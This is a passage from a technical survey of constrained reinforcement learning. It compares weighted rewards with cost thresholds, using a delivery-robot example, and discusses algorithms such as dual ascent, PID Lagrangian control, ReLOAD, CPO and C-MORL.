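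With w = 0.7, the largest shortfalls are 6 for slow, 2 for medium, 1.5 for brisk and 2.1 for fast, so brisk wins, as it does for any w between 0.5 and 1. More generally, if the ideal point is slightly better than anything attainable, the designer can select any point on the front by choosing weights that make all its weighted shortfalls equal. A policy with a smaller maximum would then have to be better than that point on every objective, and no policy is, because the point is on the front.

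The main drawback is that the maximum of two totals doesn't split into a reward for each step, which standard algorithms need. An extra collision doesn't change the maximum while the shortfall in deliveries is the larger one, but adds w to it once it isn't, so the effect of a collision depends on everything else the robot does. The maximum also ignores improvements in the smaller shortfall. A style with 8 deliveries and half a collision would tie with medium at 2, although it dominates medium. Designers usually add a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls to break such ties. Finding that w should be between 0.5 and 1 also required the complete table of styles, so the designer is no better off than with an ordinary weight.

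### What fixed behaviour costs

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions that random decisions are hard to explain to the people they affect and hard to reproduce, though carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can help with reproducibility. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are predictable, easier to implement, and make it easier for several agents to coordinate.

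Requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the return by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst, as the blog post points out. In its two-state example, suppose the agent has a 51% chance of starting on the left. If it may randomize, its best return is 0.98. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint always stays left and returns 0.49, the lowest return of any policy.

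Deterministic policies are also harder to find. With one constraint on an expected cost, the designer can easily check whether any policy meets it by ignoring the reward, minimizing the cost as in an ordinary MDP, and comparing the result with the threshold. With two constraints, the check is NP-hard if the policies must be deterministic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a route through a network of one-way streets can visit every junction exactly once and return to its start.

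The proof treats junctions as states and streets as actions, and gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting junction. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same street out of a junction, so it either comes back to the start every m steps, for a return of 1/(1 − γ^m), or never comes back, for a return of 1. With four junctions and γ = 1/2, a loop of four junctions returns 16/15 and a loop of three returns 8/7. An upper and a lower constraint can together require a return of exactly 16/15, which only a tour of all four junctions achieves. A fast feasibility check for deterministic policies would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. An agent that may randomize can get the same return by mixing shorter loops with routes that never come back, so meeting the constraints doesn't show that a tour exists, and a linear program can quickly check whether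 such an agent can meet them.

Even with one constraint on an expected cost, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan shows that a nearly optimal one can still be computed in polynomial time if the MDP is known and runs for a fixed number of steps, which had been an open question for almost 25 years. The algorithm uses no weights and searches for the policy with the lowest expected cost that reaches a given return. It extends the state with the return the agent still has to collect, and rounds these amounts to limit how many there are. It rounds only returns, not costs, so the policy still satisfies the constraint. The method handles only one constraint, because with two, finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard.

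### Policies limited to a neural network

A neural network may be able to randomize and still be unable to represent every policy, so its achievable set may not be convex. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. They call a network ε-universal if it can imitate any policy π closely enough that, in every state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε:

$$\max_s \sum_a |\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_\theta(a\mid s)| \le \varepsilon,$$

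where θ stands for the network's parameters. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) Let D_θ be the lowest bound that the dual problem gives when the agent is limited to such a network. If all totals and thresholds are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they become averages per step, then with one cost

$$v(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; v(d) - (B_r + \lambda_\varepsilon B_c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

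Here B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a threshold that is stricter by B_c ε/(1 − γ).

The bound comes from having the network imitate the best policy for the stricter threshold. Small errors in the action probabilities accumulate over time, but they change the occupancy measure by at most ε/(1 − γ). The imitation therefore meets the original threshold, and its return is at most B_r ε/(1 − γ) lower than that of the policy it imitates. Tightening the threshold lowers the best achievable return by at most a further λ_ε B_c ε/(1 − γ), because λ_ε is the slope of the front. The return of the best network policy within the threshold is thus at least the right-hand side of the bound, and the duality gap can't be larger than the difference between the bound's two ends.

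(The paper states the bound for discounted totals, but that version is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, and its network can't bring the chance of a mistake below 1% per step, so that ε = 0.02. With γ = 0.99, its return falls from 100 to about 50. The stated bound would allow a loss of only 2.)

The paper describes the loss from using a network as almost zero, which is true only if the network is very accurate. With γ = 0.99, a multiplier of 1, and rewards and costs of at most 1, the bound is 200ε. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 per step, ε would have to be at most 0.00025. If no policy meets the stricter threshold, λ_ε is infinite and there is no guarantee.

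Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot that draws its speed from a bell curve can't choose each of two speeds half the time without often driving at speeds in between. In their example with two bridges, they made the policy coarser by forcing the agent to act the same way across larger blocks of the grid. The duality gap grew, and with very large blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

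The bound applies to the best parameters a network could have, but training may stop at a much worse local optimum. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every weight, training comes within some δ of the highest possible Lagrangian, and δ then adds to the error. The theory does not limit the size of δ, which can be large, as it was for the video game character that settled into a trivial behaviour under five constraints.

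### Limits on single episodes

Even an agent that can follow any policy may have no suitable weight if the limit isn't on an expected total. For example, a steady robot and an erratic robot might make the same number of deliveries. The steady robot has one collision every day, while the erratic robot has none on 99 days out of 100 and 100 on the remaining day. Both average one collision a day, so both meet a threshold of 1 and score the same at every weight.

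Several other kinds of limit can tell them apart. In the definitions below, C is the total cost of one episode, here a day.

- A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode, for example P(C > b) ≤ δ. The version that Wachi and colleagues review limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. The designer sets a threshold on this average.
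- An almost-sure limit requires C ≤ b with probability 1.
- A state-wise limit applies to each step separately. In its strict form, the cost of every step must stay below a given level with probability 1.

| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than five collisions | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of any collision | 100% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of days | 1 | 10 |
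| CVaR, worst 1% of days | 1 | 100 |
| Most collisions in a day | 1 | 100 |

Which robots are allowed depends on the choice of measure. A 5% limit on the chance of any collision would allow the erratic robot and rule out the steady one, because a chance constraint doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the limit. A state-wise limit of one collision per step would allow both robots if the 100 collisions happen one at a time, but would rule out the erratic one if they are a single crash with a cost of 100.

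A designer can keep using expected totals by setting a stricter limit that implies the desired one. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.01 guarantees a chance constraint of 1%. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use this approach in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* for agents that must stay in a safe region for a whole episode. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of leaving the region in an episode of 1,000 steps, the approach requires the agent to be safe in 99.995% of steps on average. The guarantee holds, but the limit can be far too strict when unsafe steps come in clusters. The erratic robot collides on only 1% of days, yet its expected number of collisions is 100 times the limit of 0.01.

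### Adding the spent budget to the state

Many of these limits can be converted exactly back into limits on expected totals if the agent tracks the cost it has already incurred. For an almost-sure limit, let η be the remaining part of the budget b. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within b exactly when the cost of every step is at most the current η. Wachi and colleagues prove this, including a version with discounting, in which the remaining budget is rescaled at each step. Adding η to the state therefore turns an almost-sure limit on a total into a state-wise limit.

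A strict state-wise limit can be written in the standard form by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and setting the threshold at 0. The expected number of violations is zero only if violations have probability zero. Strict feasibility fails because no policy can have an expected cost below 0, but in a finite MDP a large enough weight still reproduces the constrained optimum.

For a chance constraint in an episode without discounting, the agent incurs a new cost of 1 at the step where its total first exceeds b, and 0 at every other step. The expected total of this new cost is the probability of exceeding b, so its threshold is δ. If the constraint is about ever entering an unsafe state, the agent only has to remember whether it has entered one.

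CVaR takes an extra step. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \left\{\, b + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

For a fixed b, the expectation counts only the cost beyond b. An agent that knows its running total can add this up step by step, so the constraint has the standard form, but the designer also has to search over b. If b isn't fixed, convexity can fail. Suppose one policy costs 10 on 5% of days and nothing otherwise, and another costs 5 every day. Both have a CVaR of 5 at the 10% level. If the robot picks between them each morning with a fair coin, the worst tenth of days is made up of the 2.5% of all days that cost 10 and another 7.5% that cost 5, which average 6.25. The mixture therefore violates a limit of 5 that both policies satisfy.

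Tracking the running total enlarges the state space, since the agent needs a separate decision for every possible total. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this can't always be avoided. It studies budgets that the running total must respect throughout every episode. The problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step, the agent takes an item or leaves it. With two or more such budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that respects them all. Randomizing doesn't help the agent here, because every possible outcome of a coin toss must respect the budget, so the agent can choose the best outcome directly.

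### Ethical agents judged one episode at a time

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested how much the difference between averages and individual episodes matters. The agents play Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and fighting creatures. In the main task, killing a harmless creature earns points but counts as an ethical violation. An agent trained only for points killed harmless creatures in 95% of episodes.

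One group of agents had fixed weights from 0.1 to 10 on a penalty of 10 per violation. A second group had a constraint on the average number of violations per episode, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusted during training. A third had penalties that in some versions also ended the episode. The researchers' own method scores each episode as a whole:

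$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - n)\big)\,R - n,$$

where R is the game score, n is the number of violations, k is the number allowed, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The first factor is about 0.998 when n = k and about 0.002 when n = k + 1, so an agent that goes over its budget loses nearly all its points for the episode. A strict version allows no violations and charges 10 for each.

The agent sees its running totals, and its reward at each step is the change in u, so the rewards add up to the final u. For example, if k = 1 and an agent with 20 points and one violation commits a second, u falls from about 19 to about −2. No weighted sum can express this preference, but an ordinary reward can if the state includes the totals. With a discount factor below 1, the rewards no longer add up exactly to the final u. The training runs used a factor of 0.99, which changed the game score in the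 main task by about 3 points compared with undiscounted training.

All the methods did about equally well on average score and average violations. Each lost 5 to 6 points out of 37 when it avoided nearly all violations. Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average scores.

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst 10% of episodes |
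|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Threshold of 0.5 on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight, in the last row, had the most bad episodes partly because it committed nearly twice as many violations per step as the agent with the budget. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a violation is 1 point and the gain is about 2.5. The agent with the threshold is a fairer comparison, since its score and violation rate were almost the same as those of the agent with the budget. The difference between these two is small but in the expected direction, and the agent with the threshold had never been given a limit on single episodes. The difference was much larger in a second task, which limits how much wood the agent may cut. There, the agent with a budget of one violation exceeded it in 10% of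 episodes, compared with 55% for an agent with a constraint on the average. However, one training run in that task collapsed, and there were only three runs per setting.

The researchers also gave the running totals to agents with fixed weights, to check whether the totals alone explained the result. One of these agents averaged 1.12 violations in its worst episodes and scored only 32.5. The agent with the budget had fewer violations and a higher score, which suggests that the objective made the difference.

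The weights fail in these results because two agents with the same average score and average violations can distribute their violations over episodes very differently. Unsupported points aren't the cause, since, as Singh and colleagues note, every point on the front of those two averages can be reached with some weight. The distribution of violations doesn't matter for a power or bandwidth budget, and there the researchers recommend the simpler constraint on the average.

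## How training adjusts the weights until the thresholds are met

A designer who knows an MDP completely can compute λ* with a linear program, but an agent that learns from experience has to search for the weight while still learning the policy. The usual method is dual ascent, which raises the weight on a cost when that cost exceeds its threshold and lowers the weight when the cost is below the threshold.

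### Dual ascent on the delivery robot

The designer supplies a reward, a cost, a threshold d, a step size η and a starting weight, often 0. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost $J_c$.
2. Update the weight: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$.
3. Improve the policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$ with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

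In the simplest version, the third step finds the best policy for the current weight. Suppose the delivery robot has a threshold of 2, η is 0.4 and the weight starts at 0.

| Round | Weight λ | Best style | Deliveries | Collisions | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | 3 | 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Fast | 10 | 3 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Fast | 10 | 3 | 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 |
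| 4 | 1.2 | Medium | 8 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Fast | 10 | 3 | 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | Medium | 8 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |

From the third round on, the weight alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, and the robot between fast and medium. A fast round and a medium round together average nine deliveries and two collisions, which is the constrained optimum. But whenever training stops, the robot's final policy is wrong, because fast breaks the limit and medium makes one delivery a day fewer than the optimum.

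With a smaller step size, the robot still switches between the same two styles. At η = 0.03, the weight eventually alternates between 0.99 and 1.02, very close to λ* = 1, but the robot drives fast for the first 34 rounds instead of the first three. With a threshold of 1, however, the weight goes from 0 to 0.8 to 1.6, the robot switches to medium, and the weight stops changing because the robot's cost equals the threshold.

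The update works because it lowers the bound g(λ) from the dual problem. As the weight rises, the bound changes at a rate of $d - J_c$, where $J_c$ is the cost of the best policy at that weight. At a weight of 0 the robot drives fast and exceeds the threshold by 1, so raising the weight to 0.5 lowers the bound from 10 to 9.5. (The name "ascent" comes from problems stated as minimization, where the bounds lie below the optimum and the algorithm raises them.)

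The weight also records past violations. Each update adds η times the excess over the threshold, so until the weight hits its floor of zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total excess so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore describe the multiplier as a memory. In the trace the weight never rises above 1.2, so the robot's total excess never rises above 1.2/0.4 = 3 collisions, however long training lasts. Because of the floor, staying below the threshold can offset only a limited amount of later excess.

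Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that always follows a best policy for the current weight. They assume that some policy is strictly within every threshold, that the costs are bounded and that the cost estimates are right on average. The agent then meets the thresholds in the long run with probability 1. With one constraint, its average return is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size and B is the largest possible difference between one step's cost and the threshold. For the robot, B is 2 if each style always has exactly its average number of collisions, so a step size of 0.4 guarantees an average of at least 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 deliveries a day. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of rounds, not to the last policy.

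In deep reinforcement learning, the third step usually improves the policy only a little before the weight changes again, so the policy lags behind the weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this in the problem of monitoring two regions. The weight on one region passed 1, the point at which the agent should start to stay there, after about 382,000 short runs, but the agent didn't change its behaviour until about 390,000. The weight kept growing in the meantime, which made the swings larger. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) report that with the plain update, costs oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tested.

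### Whether the weight or the policy should change slowly

Convergence proofs for these algorithms usually assume that the weight changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to become optimal for the current weight before the weight changes. Borkar made this choice in early work on learning in constrained MDPs, and Tessler and colleagues made it again for neural networks. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that the policy should instead change more slowly than the weight, because a policy that always catches up with the weight will keep jumping between extremes, as the robot does in the trace.

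Szepesvári proposes updating the policy slowly and the weight $\lambda$ quickly. For a fixed policy, the weight then grows without limit if the policy breaks the threshold and falls to zero if there is slack. The policy is therefore always trained against the weight that minimizes its Lagrangian. This minimum equals the return for a policy within the threshold and minus infinity for any other, so a policy that maximizes it solves the constrained problem. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of the Lagrangian with the weight held at its current minimizing value, so the agent can take ordinary gradient steps on $r - \lambda c$. The theorem requires the minimizing weight to be positive and finite, which it isn't here, and Szepesvári uses the theorem only to motivate the algorithm.

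He illustrates the argument with one state and two actions. The first action loses 1 unit of reward, and the agent has to choose it at least half the time, so the best probability of choosing it is 1/2. When he used a step size of 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the weight at update k, the probability approached 1/2. When he swapped the step sizes, the weight converged but the probability kept swinging between its extremes.

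Even in the successful run, Szepesvári found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying. A rough calculation, which treats the policy and the weight as an oscillator whose frequency slowly changes, suggests that with these step sizes the swings in the probability shrink in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of updates. Halving them therefore takes 256 times as many updates. Szepesvári also says he has not seen a complete analysis of the method. He says the slow weight is popular partly because its proofs are simpler and designers can use any existing algorithm for the policy.

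The two sides disagree partly because they want different things to converge. If the weight changes slowly, it can converge to λ* and the agent's average behaviour can become optimal. That is enough if the best policy at λ* is unique, as it is for the robot with a threshold of 1. If several policies tie, Szepesvári is right that convergence of the weight does not guarantee that the last policy is optimal. His remedy works in a small example without noise, but the argument for using it in larger problems was still incomplete when he wrote.

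### Averaging the policies from training

Since the average of the rounds is optimal, the designer can save the policies from training and pick one at random at the start of each run. The expected return and cost are the averages over the saved policies. Moskovitz and colleagues explain the general result behind this, which treats the agent and the weight as players in a game. An algorithm is no-regret if, on average, the player using it does nearly as well as with its best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players use no-regret algorithms, their average choices approach a saddle point. Ordinary gradient steps are no-regret in a finite MDP if the agent works with occupancy measures.

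Averaging the parameters of the neural networks instead, to get a single network, generally fails because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a problem with two states in which the agent could choose the rewarding action at most half the time. Averaging worked for policies stored as tables, but not for network parameters.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that storing every network from training is impractical, but the designer doesn't need them all when there is only one cost, because some mixture of two policies is then always optimal. The designer could save a few dozen networks, measure the return and cost of each, and find the best mixture with a small linear program, as Brooks and Geoffrion did. Measuring takes extra runs, and measurement errors carry over to the mixture.

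Averaging is also unsuitable when the designer wants every run to be a compromise between the objectives. The simulated walker that alternates between walking upright and lying on the ground can meet a limit on its average height, but it never learns to walk with its body low.

### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing many policies by training one, π(a | s, λ), that takes the weight λ as an input and so covers a range of trade-offs. They call their method A-CRL, for augmented constrained reinforcement learning. A-CRL draws random pairs of states and weights and trains the agent to maximize $r - \lambda c$ for the weight it receives. It doesn't adjust the weights during this training, so any standard learning algorithm works.

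Dual ascent starts only when the agent is in use. The weight begins at 0, and after every epoch of $T_0$ steps the agent compares its recent costs with the threshold and updates the weight. A delivery robot trained on weights from 0 to 5 would have learned to drive fast when the weight was below 1, at medium speed between 1 and 4, and slowly above 4. If it counted its collisions every evening and updated the weight with η = 0.4, it would drive fast for about three days and then roughly alternate between medium and high speed.

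For a given weight, the threshold adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not affect training and the owner can change it later without retraining the robot. If the owner lowered the threshold to 0.5 collisions, the weight would rise to about 4 and the robot would start to alternate between medium and slow.

In the largest test, an agent moved around a square area and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no reward to maximize apart from the requirements, so the test supports the guarantee on the thresholds but not the one on the return.

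The agent must measure its costs while it is working, which is difficult if harm becomes visible only months later. The guarantee also applies only over the long run. A robot working for only three days would drive fast every day and average three collisions a day, unless its owner started it at a higher weight. The agent also has to learn good behaviour for every combination of weights, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

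### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, aims to make the last policy converge, so that the designer can stop training and keep it. The robot's oscillation is easy to study if it chooses only between medium and fast. Let p be the share of fast days. With a threshold of 2, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = 9 + 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)(1 - \lambda).$$

The saddle point is at p = 1/2 and λ = 1. Suppose that the robot changes p gradually, by η times the slope of L, instead of jumping to the best style. Each update then changes p by 2η(1 − λ) and the weight λ by η(2p − 1). The point (p, λ) moves at right angles to the line from it to the saddle point, so each step takes it slightly further away. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the saddle point grows by 4% per update until p reaches 0 or 1 or the weight reaches 0.

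An optimistic update replaces each slope by twice the current slope minus the previous one. In effect, it assumes that the slope will keep changing as it just has. The rule for the weight becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(2J_c^{k} - J_c^{k-1} - d)\bigr),$$

where k numbers the updates. The policy likewise uses twice the current weighted values of its actions minus the previous ones. These corrections bend the path inwards. In the robot's problem with η = 0.1, the squared distance from the saddle point eventually shrinks by about 4% per update.

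Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last weight converge together to a saddle point if the agent works with occupancy measures and the step size is small enough. They also prove that making only one of the two optimistic isn't enough in general, so a designer can't rely on changing only the rule for the weight and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone. With a neural network, the agent has to keep a copy of its previous value network, which estimates future reward and cost, to compare old and new values on the same data. It also needs a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move in one update. In the two-state problem, a version without a trust region didn't converge.

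In Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, the researchers limited how long the paddle could stay on the left side of the screen. With the standard updates, the agent alternated between catching every ball while exceeding the limit and obeying the limit while ignoring balls that fell on the left. With ReLOAD, it waited on the right until the last moment, then moved left to catch the ball. The walker with a height limit learned to walk on its knees.

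This is consistent with the scalarization fallacy because ReLOAD adjusts the weight in response to the agent's cost throughout training, which lets it find the right policy among those that tie at λ*. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory for that case.

### Controlling the weight like a thermostat

Stooke and colleagues don't change the policy update. They adjust the weight as a thermostat adjusts heating, by comparing a measurement (the cost) with a target (the threshold). Engineers call plain dual ascent integral control, because the weight depends on the accumulated gap between the cost and the threshold. It reacts late. The weight keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the threshold, so it is highest just as the cost gets back to the threshold, and the cost then falls too far.

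PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative, is the standard remedy in engineering. After each estimate of the cost, the algorithm computes

$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad D = \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{previous}}),$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D).$$

The designer chooses the three constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives integral control alone, which is dual ascent with a step size of $K_I$.

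- The proportional term $K_P\Delta$ depends on the current violation, so it rises and falls with the cost and damps the oscillations.
- The integral term $K_I I$ remembers past violations. It is the only term that can keep the weight positive once the cost has settled at the threshold.
- The derivative term $K_D D$ raises the weight while the cost is still rising, even if it hasn't reached the threshold. It ignores falling costs, so it never slows an improvement.

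Suppose the threshold is 2, the running total I is 4, and the cost jumps from 1.5 to 2.5. With $K_P = 0.5$, $K_I = 0.1$ and $K_D = 0.2$, the new weight is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the cost then falls to 2, the weight drops to 0.45 at once. Integral control alone would have raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.45 and left it there. With proportional control alone, a robot that drove fast would exceed the threshold by 1 and get a weight of 0.5, which is too low to make it slow down, so it would keep driving fast.

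An optimistic update of the weight alone is PID control with $K_P = K_I = \eta$ and no derivative term, except in how it treats the floor at zero. In the robot's problem, a proportional term of this size only just cancels the outward spiral, so p and λ circle the saddle point. If $K_P$ is larger than $K_I$ and the steps are small, the path spirals inwards even with the same policy update. Stooke and colleagues used values such as $K_P = 1$ and $K_I = 0.001$, so the result that one optimistic player is not enough doesn't count against their method.

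Their theoretical analysis covers a simpler problem with an equality constraint and smooth functions, and shows that the proportional term adds damping without changing the solution. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, a proportional term removed most of the oscillations and the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting. A large $K_I$ on its own also kept the cost under control, but the weight jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from plain dual ascent, even after considerable tuning.

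The right constants grow in proportion to the rewards, because λ* does. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the controller responds as if all three constants were ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost's gradient to the same length as the reward's before applying the weight, so that a weight of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. With this correction, training on a simple navigation task went almost identically whether the rewards were a tenth of their original size, unchanged, or ten times as large.

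### Thresholds that no policy can meet

Dual ascent gives no signal when a threshold is infeasible. Suppose the robot has only the medium and fast styles and the threshold is 0.5. The robot's cost exceeds the threshold by at least 0.5 in every round, so with η = 0.4 the weight rises indefinitely, by at least 0.2 per round.

In this small example, the growing weight does little harm at first, because the robot settles on medium, the safest style it has. If the situation changes, though, the large weight causes a problem engineers call windup. After 100 rounds the weight is about 20. If the robot then learned to drive slowly, it could meet the threshold, and the best policy would mix slow and medium driving evenly. But slow driving reduces the weight by only 0.2 per round, so the robot would drive slowly for about 80 rounds before the weight fell to 4 and it tried medium again.

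With a neural network, a very large weight also makes the updates to the policy very large, and training can collapse, as it did for the video game character that was never allowed to touch the ground. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates at a steady size but doesn't make the threshold attainable. As the weight grows, the reward's share of the objective approaches zero, and the agent eventually learns only to reduce the cost.

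PID control and ReLOAD have the same problem, since both accumulate the excess. The guarantee for A-CRL assumes a strictly feasible policy, and without one the weight soon leaves the range the agent trained on. A designer can still use the weight as a warning. If some policy is known to be strictly within the threshold, λ* cannot exceed the upper limit derived earlier, which is 3 for the robot with a threshold of 2. A weight that stays far above this limit suggests that the agent is learning too slowly or has got stuck. If no such policy is known and the weight climbs steadily, the threshold may be impossible to meet.

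### Updates without a running multiplier

Some algorithms don't carry a weight from one update to the next. The best known is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO considers only policies close to the current one and looks for the one with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the threshold. If none qualifies, it takes a step that reduces the cost.

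Suppose the robot starts by driving at medium speed every day, and each update can change its share of fast days by at most 0.1. The share rises to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5, where the expected number of collisions reaches 2 and the constraint prevents any further increase. If the robot starts by driving fast every day, CPO lowers the share until it reaches 0.5. With exact estimates, CPO stops at this constrained optimum without oscillating, and it needs no step size for the weight.

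CPO takes the same inputs as dual ascent, apart from the limit on the size of each change, and produces a single policy. It also aims to keep every policy during training within the threshold. According to Stooke and colleagues, this guarantee is only approximate. It relies on a bound on how much the returns of two nearby policies can differ. Each update requires a time-consuming search for an acceptable step, whereas dual ascent adds one line to an ordinary algorithm. If the threshold is infeasible, CPO spends all its updates on reducing the cost and neglects the reward, although this doesn't drive up a weight.

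A simpler approach is to check the constraints before each update and, if the agent is breaking one, to follow only that constraint's gradient, ignoring the rewards until the constraint is met. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) does this for agents with several rewards as well as constraints. The robot's share of fast days would hover around one half, rising while the robot was within the limit and falling when it wasn't. Small steps keep these movements small, whereas in dual ascent a small step size for the weight doesn't prevent the robot from switching completely between styles.

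### Learning many trade-offs and then choosing

All the methods so far except A-CRL need the threshold before training. A designer who is unsure of it can train policies for many trade-offs and choose later. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general scheme called LP3 ("Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel"), which treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives. One part learns a preference, which is a set of weights on the objectives, and the other learns a policy for that preference. The designer can choose different methods for each part, and one combination is the same as dual ascent. Another version learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for designers who don't know the exact constraint in advance.

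*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents C-MORL, an algorithm that uses weights and then thresholds to find a set of policies spread over the whole Pareto front. In the first stage, it trains several policies in parallel, each with its own fixed weights. In the second, it looks for gaps in the front by picking policies whose neighbours are far away, then trains each of them further to improve one objective while keeping the others above thresholds.

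For the delivery robot, a weight of 0.5 in the first stage would produce fast driving and a weight of 5 would produce slow driving, but neither would produce medium driving. The algorithm could then start from slow driving and maximize deliveries while keeping collisions to at most two a day. If training succeeded, the result would be the even mixture of medium and fast driving, with nine deliveries, which no fixed weight would have made the only optimal policy.

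The algorithm sets the thresholds using the policies it already has. Liu and colleagues prove that the new policy is on the Pareto front if each threshold is at least as strict as the next worse value among the existing policies. Strictly speaking, this also requires that there are no ties like the one between fast and reckless driving.

In its second stage, C-MORL uses an interior-point method, which adds a penalty that grows steeply as the policy approaches a threshold from the permitted side. Such methods usually need a starting policy that already meets the thresholds. Stooke and colleagues consider this a drawback for agents that begin with random behaviour, but C-MORL starts each extension from a trained policy and can set thresholds which that policy meets, so infeasible thresholds are not much of a concern. C-MORL also avoids the grid of subproblems in the ε-constraint method. Liu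 and colleagues tested it with up to nine objectives.

The output is a finite list of policies with their measured returns. Liu and colleagues assume that the user then states weights and receives the policy with the highest weighted score. If the measurements are exact, this user never needs a policy from the middle of a straight edge, because a corner always scores at least as well. Policies in the middle are useful to someone who chooses by threshold. If the limit is two collisions and the list contains only slow, medium and fast, the robot's owner has to accept medium, which makes eight deliveries, while the extra policy makes nine within the same limit. If the limit falls between two policies on the list, the owner has to take the safer one or mix the two.

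A single network that takes the threshold as an input could fill such gaps. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a system from DeepMind that does this for simulated robots, which had to reach a given success rate with as little energy as possible. The researchers trained the network on a range of thresholds at once, partly to avoid solving each problem separately and partly so that it would generalize to thresholds it hadn't seen. The oscillations also became smaller. The user can then specify a level of success without finding any weights. However, the network also accepts levels that the agent can't reach, so the user still has to measure whether the agent reaches the specified level.

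## How predictable the weights are and how well thresholds are met

Dual ascent finds a weight during training, but it lengthens training and can oscillate. A designer who could work out λ* from the threshold could instead train once with a fixed weight. Experiments on standard test tasks suggest that this rarely works, because the right weight differs several-fold between similar tasks. Algorithms that adjust the weight do better, although individual training runs often end above the threshold even when the average is below it.

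### Why the threshold doesn't reveal the weight

λ* is the slope of a Pareto front that the designer doesn't know before training, so a value from an earlier project helps only if nothing that shapes the front has changed. For example, multiplying the rewards by a constant multiplies λ* by the same constant.

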